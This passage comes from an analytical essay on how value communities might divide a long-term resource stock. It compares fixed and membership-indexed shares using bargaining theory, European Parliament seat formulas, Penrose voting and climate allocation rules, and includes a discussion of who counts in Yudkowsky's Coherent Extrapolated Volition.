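Both arguments treat claims as belonging to persons. Alternatively, each community could have a claim as the representative of a set of values. The view that galaxies should be left untouched is no truer when a million people hold it than when a thousand do, so someone who wants the future to make room for several moral views might give each view the same weight. New members would then bring no new claim.

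Economists who study bargaining between groups have worked out the consequences of both approaches. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a group as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. As Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, write it, the parties choose the division that maximises

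Π (x_i − d_i)^(1/c_i),

where x_i is what person i gets, d_i is what they would have without a deal, and c_i is the size of their group. A member of a group of 50 has an exponent of 1/50, so the exponents in each group add up to 1 and the group counts once. If groups of 50 and 10 divide 1,000 units and nobody gets anything without a deal, each group receives 500. That is 10 units for each member of the larger group and 50 for each member of the smaller one. If all 60 people bargained separately, the groups would receive about 833 and 167.

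The result looks like support for equal shares, but it depends on an assumption. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that this is the only solution with the following properties:

- Nobody could get more without someone else getting less.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen changes nothing.
- Changing the scale on which someone's gains are measured changes nothing of substance.
- Members of the same group who are in the same position get the same amount.
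- When groups simply divide a fixed amount and get nothing without a deal, every group receives the same total.

Nash's original solution, in which each person counts once, has all of these properties except the last. The answer to whether a community should count once or by its size is therefore one of the assumptions.

Counting each group once can also leave people worse off for joining together, as John Harsanyi pointed out. If three people bargain separately over 12 units, each gets 4. If two of them join and count as one party, they get 3 each and the outsider gets 6. Bergantiños and colleagues think this matters less where groups are fixed and nobody can leave, as when countries bargain over greenhouse gases. But people can leave a value community or found a new one with the same values. If five sects with A's beliefs replaced A, they would get five shares instead of one.

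Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports Chae and Heidhues' explanation of the paradox, which is that people who merge into one party give up their separate "rights to talk" for a single one. He designed a procedure that lets them keep those rights. Each group draws one of its members at random to propose a division, and the other members vote on it. A lottery then picks one group's proposal for the remaining groups to accept or refuse. If they refuse, the talks either start again or continue without the group that made the proposal. Each group's chance in the lottery is proportional to its size, whereas in his earlier version all groups had the same chance. For a simple division of a fixed stock, the new procedure results in the indexed share.

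A three-person example compares the two versions. Two people can get 2 units as a pair, the third can get 2.6875 alone, and all three can get 5.1875 together, so cooperation adds half a unit. If the pair has the same chance as the third person, it gets half of that gain, and each member ends up with 1.125, less than the roughly 1.135 each would get by bargaining separately. If chances are proportional to size, the pair gets two thirds of the gain, and each member ends up with about 1.167. Vidal-Puga shows in the version published in 2012 that joining forces never hurts under this procedure in convex games, where a person adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it.

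Under this procedure, a group can gain by adding a member who contributes nothing. Suppose two people can produce 1 unit together and nothing apart, so they get half each. Then somebody who contributes nothing joins one of them. If chances are proportional to size, the new pair gets two thirds of the unit. Vidal-Puga defends such results by arguing that people who contribute nothing may still have bargaining power. Those who think each person has an equal claim will welcome this, since they hold that a baby is owed something before it contributes, but those who think a group shouldn't gain by adding claimants will see it as the main fault of indexing.

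Chae and Moulin's family of solutions includes both cases, and their conditions of consistency and invariance don't single out either. The parties can use the theory to work out what follows from counting communities or counting persons, but choosing between the two is a moral decision they have to make themselves.

Bargaining outcomes also depend on what people could get by leaving, which may have little to do with what they are owed. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) give outside options to groups as well as individuals, and their solution treats a group's option as a minimum that the deal has to meet. Suppose 100 people divide 1,000 units, nobody can get anything alone, and 20 newcomers could secure 150 units by leaving together. An equal division already gives them 200, so the threat changes nothing. If they could secure 300, they would get 15 units each,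 and the other 80 people would get 8.75 each. Newcomers to a community with a fixed share have no such threat if they can take nothing with them when they leave, however strong their moral claim.

When members claim a share through their community, they can also receive less than the community received for them. Sethi and Yoo model a treaty in which two countries share finite resources, and it leaves winners and losers inside each country. Even an indexed share guarantees only that the community receives an equal portion for each newcomer, not that the newcomer gets it.

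### Communities that nobody named

If claims belong to communities, the parties have to decide which communities can have them. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary describe two ways of making a similar choice in their work on power-sharing in divided societies. In what they call corporate power-sharing, a constitution names the groups in advance, usually by ethnicity or religion. In the liberal form, which they prefer, power goes to whichever groups win support in elections.

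Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves the three seats of its presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, couldn't run for the presidency, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that their exclusion was discriminatory. Northern Ireland combines fixed and membership-indexed shares. Parties receive most ministries in proportion to their seats in the assembly, so a party founded after the 1998 peace agreement can earn one. But some decisions need enough support from both unionists and nationalists, and assembly members who register as neither have less influence over them.

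Whether an agreement names its communities is a separate question from whether its shares are fixed or indexed. Lebanon and South Tyrol both name their groups, but Lebanon fixes each religious community's seats, while South Tyrol lets each language group's quota follow the census. Suppose an agreement names only communities A and B, and 300 years later 60 people leave them to found C, which has values of its own. Under fixed shares, C's members would get nothing. Under indexing, they would have to register with a community they no longer believe in or go uncounted. A fair rule for newcomers therefore has to cover new communities as well as new people.

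An open list works well if each person brings a claim, since C then receives the portions of its 60 members and nobody gains by founding a community on paper. If each community brings one claim, an open list gives people a reason to found as many as they can. The parties could avoid that by naming the communities in advance, but then they would be deciding for all later generations which values deserve a share. Power-sharing constitutions are an imperfect guide here because they divide offices within one state, where a group without a reserved seat can still appeal to courts and a common government.

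### The people present at the start

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more the people we wished we were. The AI would look for wishes on which people agree, rather than divide resources among them. The arrangement might last indefinitely, and it needs an initial set of people whose wishes count. Yudkowsky chose everyone alive at the time and left it to them to decide whether to include others later, such as chimpanzees.

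One reason he gives is that the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Another is that including everyone avoids giving people a motive to fight over the AI. He imagines advising programmers from al-Qaeda while they advise him. Neither side could persuade the other to count only its own people, but each could ask the other to count the whole world. He also wants early mistakes to be correctable. People who start with a collective decision can later choose to let every individual go their own way, but if the programmers fix at the outset who counts as an individual and how individuals interact, nobody can undo an error. And he thinks at least some key decisions rightfully belong to people alive today, though "not beyond the rethinking of future generations".

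None of these is an argument that people born later have weaker claims, and the essay gives no formula for how much weight they should get. It also acknowledges that letting the first group decide is risky. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after the AI had worked out their better-informed wishes, they might vote to exclude the rest.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the proposal, adds that the people now alive are an obvious group to agree on because they include everyone in the current political process. The dead can't protest being left out, and the living can still choose to include them. The page argues for including infants and isolated tribes, who have no power either, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. That reason applies equally to people who haven't been born. A reader commenting below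 the page also doubts that counting only the living is such an obvious choice, imagining someone with many children who wants future generations to have weight.

Avoiding conflict is a good reason to start with the people who can object, but in a long-lasting deal this reason doesn't keep favoring the founders. Newcomers can't object at the signing, but they may later outnumber everyone who could. Yudkowsky's first group would decide about newcomers with far more knowledge than anyone has now, and perhaps with more generous wishes. In a deal among value communities, the decision would fall to members whose own shares shrink each time they admit someone.

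## Rules between fixed and fully indexed shares

A deal can give a community partial credit for new members. Suppose A and B sign as equals, with 100 members each, and divide 1,000 units. Later A has 900 members and B still has 100. A gets 50% under fixed shares and 90% under full indexing, and several rules give it a share in between.

### One example under five rules

The simplest compromise is a mix of the two rules:

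s_i = (1 − m) f_i + m n_i/N,

where f_i is the share community i received at signing and m is the weight on current membership. If m is one half, A gets half of 50% plus half of 90%, or 70%.

Another rule gives every community the same floor and divides the rest by membership. With a floor of 20% each, 60% of the stock remains, and A gets 20% plus nine tenths of 60%, or 74%. Because A and B signed as equals, this gives the same result as a mix with m = 0.6. If A had signed with 70% and B with 30%, a mix would keep some of A's early advantage, but the floor would still be 20% for each. A guaranteed minimum instead divides the whole stock by membership unless that would leave a community below the minimum. With a minimum of 20%, B would have 20% and A would have 80%.

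A degressive rule gives larger communities more, but less than in proportion to their size. One family of such rules uses a power r between 0 and 1:

s_i = n_i^r / Σ n_j^r.

With r = 1, this rule is full indexing, and with r = 0, every community gets the same share. The square-root rule sets r to one half. A then has a weight of 30 and B a weight of 10, so A gets 75%.

| Rule | A's share with 900 members | B's share | B's share if A has a million members |
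|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal mix | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% floor each, the rest by membership | 74% | 26% | 20% |
| Square root | 75% | 25% | 1% |
| Indexed | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |

The three compromises give B shares within five percentage points of each other when A has 900 members, but the shares differ widely when A has a million. The mix and the floor protect part of B's share however large A becomes. The square-root rule only slows the decline in B's share, so it gives little protection against a community that can easily copy digital minds.

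A's newcomers will object to that protection because it leaves each of them with less than a member of B. Under the equal mix, when A has 900 members, each of them has 0.78 units and each member of B has 3. When A has a million members, each has less than a thousandth of a unit, while each member of B still has 2.5.

### Weaker incentives to grow

In the earlier model of the contest for members, k equal communities compete for a stock of V units. Under a mix of fixed and indexed shares, only a fraction m of the stock depends on membership, so the communities spend m times as much as they would under full indexing.

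A power rule has a similar effect. When all the communities have n members, an additional member brings a community rV(k − 1)/(k²n) units, which is r times the gain under indexing. Each community therefore stops growing at r times the size it would reach under full indexing. Two communities that would together spend 50 of 100 units under indexing spend 25 under either the equal mix or the square-root rule.

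But the result for the power rule holds only between communities of equal size. In general, a community gains about rV s_i(1 − s_i)/n_i from one more member. In the example with 900 and 100 members, B would gain 0.90 units from another member under indexing, 0.45 under the equal mix and 0.94 under the square-root rule. A would gain 0.10, 0.05 and just over 0.10. The square-root rule rewards growth slightly more than indexing does for both communities because it keeps their shares closer to equal, and a change in relative size moves more of the stock when shares are closer.

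The same thing happens when one community needs far fewer resources to add a member. The next table repeats the case in which B needs 99 times as many resources as A to add a member, and the stock is large enough that fractions of a member can be ignored.

| Rule | A's share | Spent by both together | Left to B after its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed | 99% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Square root | 90.9% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
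| Equal mix | 74.5% | 1% | 25% |

The square-root rule wastes about four times as much as indexing here, but B should still prefer it because B ends up with about 500 times as much as under indexing. The equal mix wastes the least and leaves B the most, but A would have to accept a much smaller share.

### Splitting into more communities

Under the square-root rule, A can split up to regain the share it lost. If its 900 members form nine recognised communities of 100, each has a weight of 10, the same as B, and together they get 90%. If they form 900 communities of one member each, they get 98.9%. B's members would presumably split up too, leaving 1,000 communities of equal weight. A's former members would then have 90% again, the same as under indexing, but every community would have been broken up.

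It also discourages communities from uniting. Two communities of 100 with identical values have a combined weight of 20 if they stay apart, but only 14.1 if they merge.

Floors also give a community a reason to split. If A divides in two and each half receives its own 20% floor, the floors use up 60% of the stock, and A's halves together get 76% instead of 74%. With five communities, the floors would use up all of it. The parties could instead set aside 40% for all the floors together, however many communities there are. But A could then divide into nine and collect nine tenths of both the floors and the rest, for a total of 90%.

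Such rules therefore need someone to control which groups count as communities. A minimum size of 100 wouldn't stop A's nine parts from qualifying. A test of whether their values really differ might, but A's members could easily adopt nine versions of their doctrine to pass it. Some large communities also contain schools of thought that disagree deeply. Whoever ran the test would decide who gets about 15% of the stock by ruling on whether A was one community or nine.

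The mix avoids this problem if the fixed part stays with the signatories and their successors. When A splits, its parts divide A's original half between them, and their portions of the membership part add up to what A had before. Neither a split nor a merger therefore changes the total. New communities are at a disadvantage, however. If people who have left both A and B found C, they receive a portion of the membership part, but nothing from the fixed part unless A or B lets them have some of it.

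### Seats in the European Parliament

The Cambridge Compromise is a formula for allocating seats in the European Parliament that guarantees each state a minimum. Seven mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge in January 2011 at the request of the Parliament's constitutional committee, which wanted a formula to replace "political bartering" over seats and allow a new allocation every five years (Grimmett 2011, *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*). EU law limited the Parliament to 751 seats, gave each state between 6 and 96, and required the allocation to be degressive.

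Under the group's proposal, known as the Cambridge Compromise, a state with population p receives

min(5 + p/d, 96)

seats, rounded up to a whole number. The divisor d is the same for every state, and officials adjust it until the seats add up to the total. With the populations of 2011, d was 819,000. Malta, with about 413,000 people, would have had 6 seats, and Germany, with about 82 million, would have had 96. Each Maltese member would have represented about 69,000 people and each German member about 852,000.

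The base of 5 seats for each of the 27 states totals 135, or 18% of the Parliament. Rounding up adds about half a seat more per state, so the formula is close to a mix in which population has a weight of 0.8.

Grimmett reports that the group also considered power rules and other curves. These could fit the existing allocation more smoothly, but the choice of curve seemed arbitrary, and the formula would have been harder to explain to citizens. The base, unlike a curve, had a rationale in the EU treaties, which treat states as equals and citizens as equals. The base seats can represent the states and the remaining seats the people. Value communities could reason in the same way. Those who think each set of values has one claim could accept an equal base, and those who think each person has one claim could accept a proportional remainder. They would still have to agree on the size of the base,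 which this reasoning doesn't determine.

Rounding to whole seats can violate the Parliament's requirement that members from larger states represent more people than members from smaller ones. The formula would have given Belgium 19 seats and slightly smaller Portugal 18, so each Portuguese member would have represented more people than each Belgian one. The group proposed checking this requirement before rounding. Divisible resources don't need rounding, and a deal about galaxies would have so many units that rounding would hardly matter.

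When another state joins, its seats come mostly from the larger states. Croatia would have received 11 seats, two from France and one each from nine other states. The group discussed reducing the base as the EU grew, for example to 135/n seats for n states. The base seats would then always add up to 135, and a newcomer would reduce every other state's base equally. A similar rule for value communities would stop floors from using up the whole stock, although A would still gain by splitting.

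Germany could also have gained by splitting. Two halves with about 41 million people each would have received 55 seats each at the same divisor, 110 in total, though the divisor would have had to rise slightly. But a country is unlikely to divide itself for 14 extra seats, and a new state can join the EU only if every existing member agrees. A value community might be able to divide by a vote of its own members, so the European formula would be much less safe to use among value communities.

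The Parliament shelved the proposal, which would have raised France from 74 seats to 85 and cut Portugal, Hungary and the Czech Republic from 22 to 18 each. The constitutional committee had asked for a formula free of politics, but the states that would lose seats had little reason to want one. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) calls such losses a major political obstacle and reports that the committee accepted none of the four methods presented to it at a workshop in January 2017, including the Cambridge Compromise.

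One response is to phase the formula in. *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (2011) keeps the base of 5 seats per state but divides the other 616 in proportion to population raised to a power. It presents this as a possible transition from the allocation then in use to the Cambridge Compromise, in which the power is 1. A and B could likewise agree to raise the weight on membership from zero to one half over five centuries. Each step would be small, and a community that expected to shrink could plan for it. But communities would know that members will count for more later, so some would start growing well before the weight rose.

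### Square-root weights for votes

The justification for the square-root rule applies to votes rather than resources. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed the rule in 1946 for assemblies in which each country casts its votes as a block. The aim is to give every citizen the same chance of affecting the result.

Suppose the majority within each community decides how its delegate votes. If N people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome is about √(2/(πN)). This is 2.7% in A, which has 900 members, and 8% in B, which has 100. A member of B is therefore three times as likely to determine how B's delegate votes as a member of A is to determine how A's delegate votes. To give members of both communities the same influence on the final decision, A's delegate needs three times the power of B's, which is the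 ratio of √900 to √100. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) states the general condition that each state's voting power must be proportional to the square root of its population.

Voting power differs from voting weight. If A has 75% of the weight and B has 25%, A wins every vote under simple majority and B has no power. If a decision needs more than 75%, either can block it, so they have equal power. No threshold makes A exactly three times as powerful as B. With many members of different sizes, though, the right threshold can bring power close to weight. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, proposed weights proportional to the square root of population and a threshold of 62% for the EU Council, where governments vote. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* puts the best threshold for 27 states at about 61.4%.

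The EU has not adopted this system. Kirsch and Langner (2008) found in *Invariably Suboptimal* that even with better thresholds, the voting rules of the Nice and Lisbon treaties stayed far from square-root power. They also describe Penrose's rule as ideal only under certain assumptions.

The assumption that people vote independently is especially doubtful for value communities, because their members have been brought together by what they want. Independent voters usually split fairly evenly, with an average margin of about 24 votes among 900 people and 8 among 100, again a ratio of three to one. But if everyone in A votes for a proposal and everyone in B votes against it, the margins are 900 and 100, and the case for proportional weights is much stronger. The argument also gives no reason to divide galaxies in proportion to the square root of membership, because people can benefit from a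 galaxy without casting a deciding vote.

When only two communities vote, A wins every vote under all the compromises in the first table, because 70%, 74% and 75% are majorities just as 90% is. Tillin and colleagues suggest that India use two chambers, with seats in the lower house closer to population and more equal weight for the states in the upper house. Seats in India's present upper house largely follow population, so it does little to protect smaller states. Two chambers would give B a veto, but if A and B are the only parties, they would deadlock just as they would with half the votes each. They could instead settle disputes by a lottery that A wins 70% of the time. This would be a real compromise, though both might refuse to leave their most important decisions to chance.

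### Averages, delays and limits on change

Tillin and colleagues list several possible compromises between India's northern and southern states over parliamentary seats. Parliament could use a degressive formula, give each state a minimum number of seats and divide the rest by population, average several censuses, or use an intermediate census such as that of 2001 or 2011. Averaging each state's current seats with its proportional share of the 2011 population would give Tamil Nadu 35 or 36 seats, compared with 39 now and 32 under a proportional allocation. Uttar Pradesh would have 84 or 85, compared with 80 now and 89 under a proportional allocation.

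An averaging rule can give different results depending on whether it averages member counts or shares. Suppose A grows at a steady rate from 100 members to 900 over a century, so that it has 300 after 50 years, while B stays at 100. If the parties average the counts from the start, middle and end of the century, A has 433 members to B's 100 and gets 81%. If they instead average A's shares at those three times (50%, 75% and 90%), A gets 72%. Averaging counts favours growing communities, because their latest and largest count contributes most to the average.

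A delayed count uses membership figures from some years earlier. With a delay of 50 years, A's share would be 75% at the end of the century, and if A stopped growing then, its share would reach 90% after another 50 years. Averages and delays therefore only postpone full indexing, whereas the effect of a mix or a floor is permanent.

How far a delay weakens the contest depends on how much communities care about the distant future. Singer (2006), in *Ethics and Climate Change*, notes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 in 40 years is worth $142 today. A community that discounted at this rate would value the reward for a new member about a seventh as much if it had to wait 40 years. At 2%, which Singer considers closer to the usual return on safe investments, it would value the reward 45% as much. He also argues that discounting future suffering and death needs an ethical justification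 that economists have not provided. A delay would hardly deter communities that share his view, and those most interested in dividing distant galaxies are probably among the most patient.

The parties could also limit how much a share can change at each review. With a review every 25 years and a limit of 5 percentage points, A's share would rise from 50% to 55%, 60%, 65% and then 70% after a century. If its numbers then stayed the same, its share would reach 90% after another century. The limit also reduces the damage from a bad count. When A and B have 50 members each, 50 false names would raise A's share from 50% to 67% under plain indexing, but only to 55% under the limit, and an honest count at the next review would reverse the change. A would also gain at most 5 points from a billion copies that exist only on the day of the count.

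Some proposals go further and ensure that no state loses seats. *A 700-seat no-loss composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (2017) gives every state 5 seats plus one for every 890,000 citizens or part of that number, then adjusts the result so that no state's total falls. Britain's planned departure from the EU made this easier by freeing 73 seats. Tillin and colleagues describe a version for India that enlarges the lower house to about 775 seats. They see a political advantage in it, since no legislator would have to support an amendment that threatened their own seat.

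But Kerala would keep its 20 seats in a larger house, so its share would fall from 3.7% to 2.6%. A state can lose influence under a rule that protects its number of seats, which is one reason the rule wouldn't satisfy the south. Communities that divide a fixed stock can't use this method. Their shares always add up to 1, so if no share may fall, none can rise, and the shares are fixed again.

### Population limits in climate agreements

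Writers on climate policy have looked for ways to share emission rights by population without rewarding population growth. Singer compares the atmosphere to a lake that 200 villages use to dispose of their waste. Giving each village the same quota would be unfair to people in the larger ones. He proposes an indexed share, which divides the total waste the lake can absorb by the number of people around it, then multiplies the result by each village's population.

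de la Croix and Gosseries (2012), in *The natalist bias of pollution control*, quote a list of safeguards from the climate economist Michael Grubb. A scheme could count only people above a certain age, use the population of some years earlier, fix a historical date, or include a term that reduces a country's allocation when its population grows quickly. With an age limit of 18, a baby born into A would bring it nothing for 18 years, but an adult convert would count at once. The limit would therefore shift some of A's effort from births to conversion.

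Unlike a historical date, a future cut-off date rewards growth until it arrives. Contraction and Convergence, a scheme that the Global Commons Institute began promoting in the 1990s, would gradually move countries from shares based on past emissions to equal shares per head. Negotiators could choose a year after which population growth earned no further rights. If value communities chose a future year, they would compete for members until then. The winner would keep its gains permanently, so the contest could consume as much as the fully indexed contest in the earlier model, where the communities also divide the whole stock by a single count.

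A penalty for growth works better than it first appears. Suppose a community with n members now and b members at signing has the weight

n^r × b^(1 − r).

With r at one half, A's weight is √(900 × 100) = 300 and B's is 100, so A gets 75%, as under the square-root rule. But A no longer gains by splitting. If it forms nine communities of 100, each inherits a ninth of A's original 100 members and has a weight of 33.3, so their combined weight is still 300. An uneven division can only reduce the total.

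This rule rewards certain mergers instead. Suppose a third community, C, signed with 100 members and has one left. Separately, A and C have weights of 300 and 10. If they merge, their combined membership is 901 now and was 200 at signing, which gives the new community a weight of about 424. Growing communities would therefore try to absorb dying ones, whatever the dying ones believed. A community founded after the signing would have no weight unless its members could bring part of an older community's signing count with them.

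de la Croix and Gosseries think countries would rarely encourage births to gain emission rights, because a larger population would probably cost them more than the rights were worth. That is plausible for emissions, but much less so where each new member might bring in a galaxy. Their own concern is that limits on pollution could raise births under any formula. In their model, adults divide their time between work, leisure and raising children. A cap on emissions acts as a tax on work but not on raising children, so people work less and have more of them. The same could happen under fixed shares if a deal taxed or limited what people produce. One remedy they consider is to cap population as well.

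### Shares based on a forecast

According to the philosopher James Garvey, whom de la Croix and Gosseries quote, Singer has also proposed basing each country's allocation on its estimated future population, to avoid penalising countries with many young people. Such a country's population will grow for decades even if every couple has only two children, because its children have yet to become parents. A count on the day of signing would not include this growth.

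Suppose value communities fix their shares in proportion to forecast membership, and forecasters expect A to grow from 100 members to 300 in a century while B stays at 100. A permanently receives 75%, or 750 of every 1,000 units. If A grows to 900 members instead, the extra growth does not increase its share, so it has 0.83 units per member while B has 2.5. If A reaches only 150, it has 5 units per member, twice as many as B. Members who care about their own portion would therefore gain if their community fell short of the forecast.

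Any error in the forecast is also permanent. If forecasters overestimate A's growth by half a percentage point a year, their figure for A will be about 4.5 times too high after 300 years. Even for Kerala, official projections less than 20 years ahead differed by more than a tenth.

Communities would compete over the forecast before signing. A could encourage its members to have children early or recruit young people, so that forecasters expected more growth. It could also promise large families that its members then didn't have. The parties could reduce this by basing the forecast only on the ages of existing members and assuming the same number of children per person in every community. This would give communities credit for growth already on its way, as Singer wanted.

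They could also correct the forecast at later reviews. But if A expects a correction to raise its share after it grows, it again has a reason to grow.
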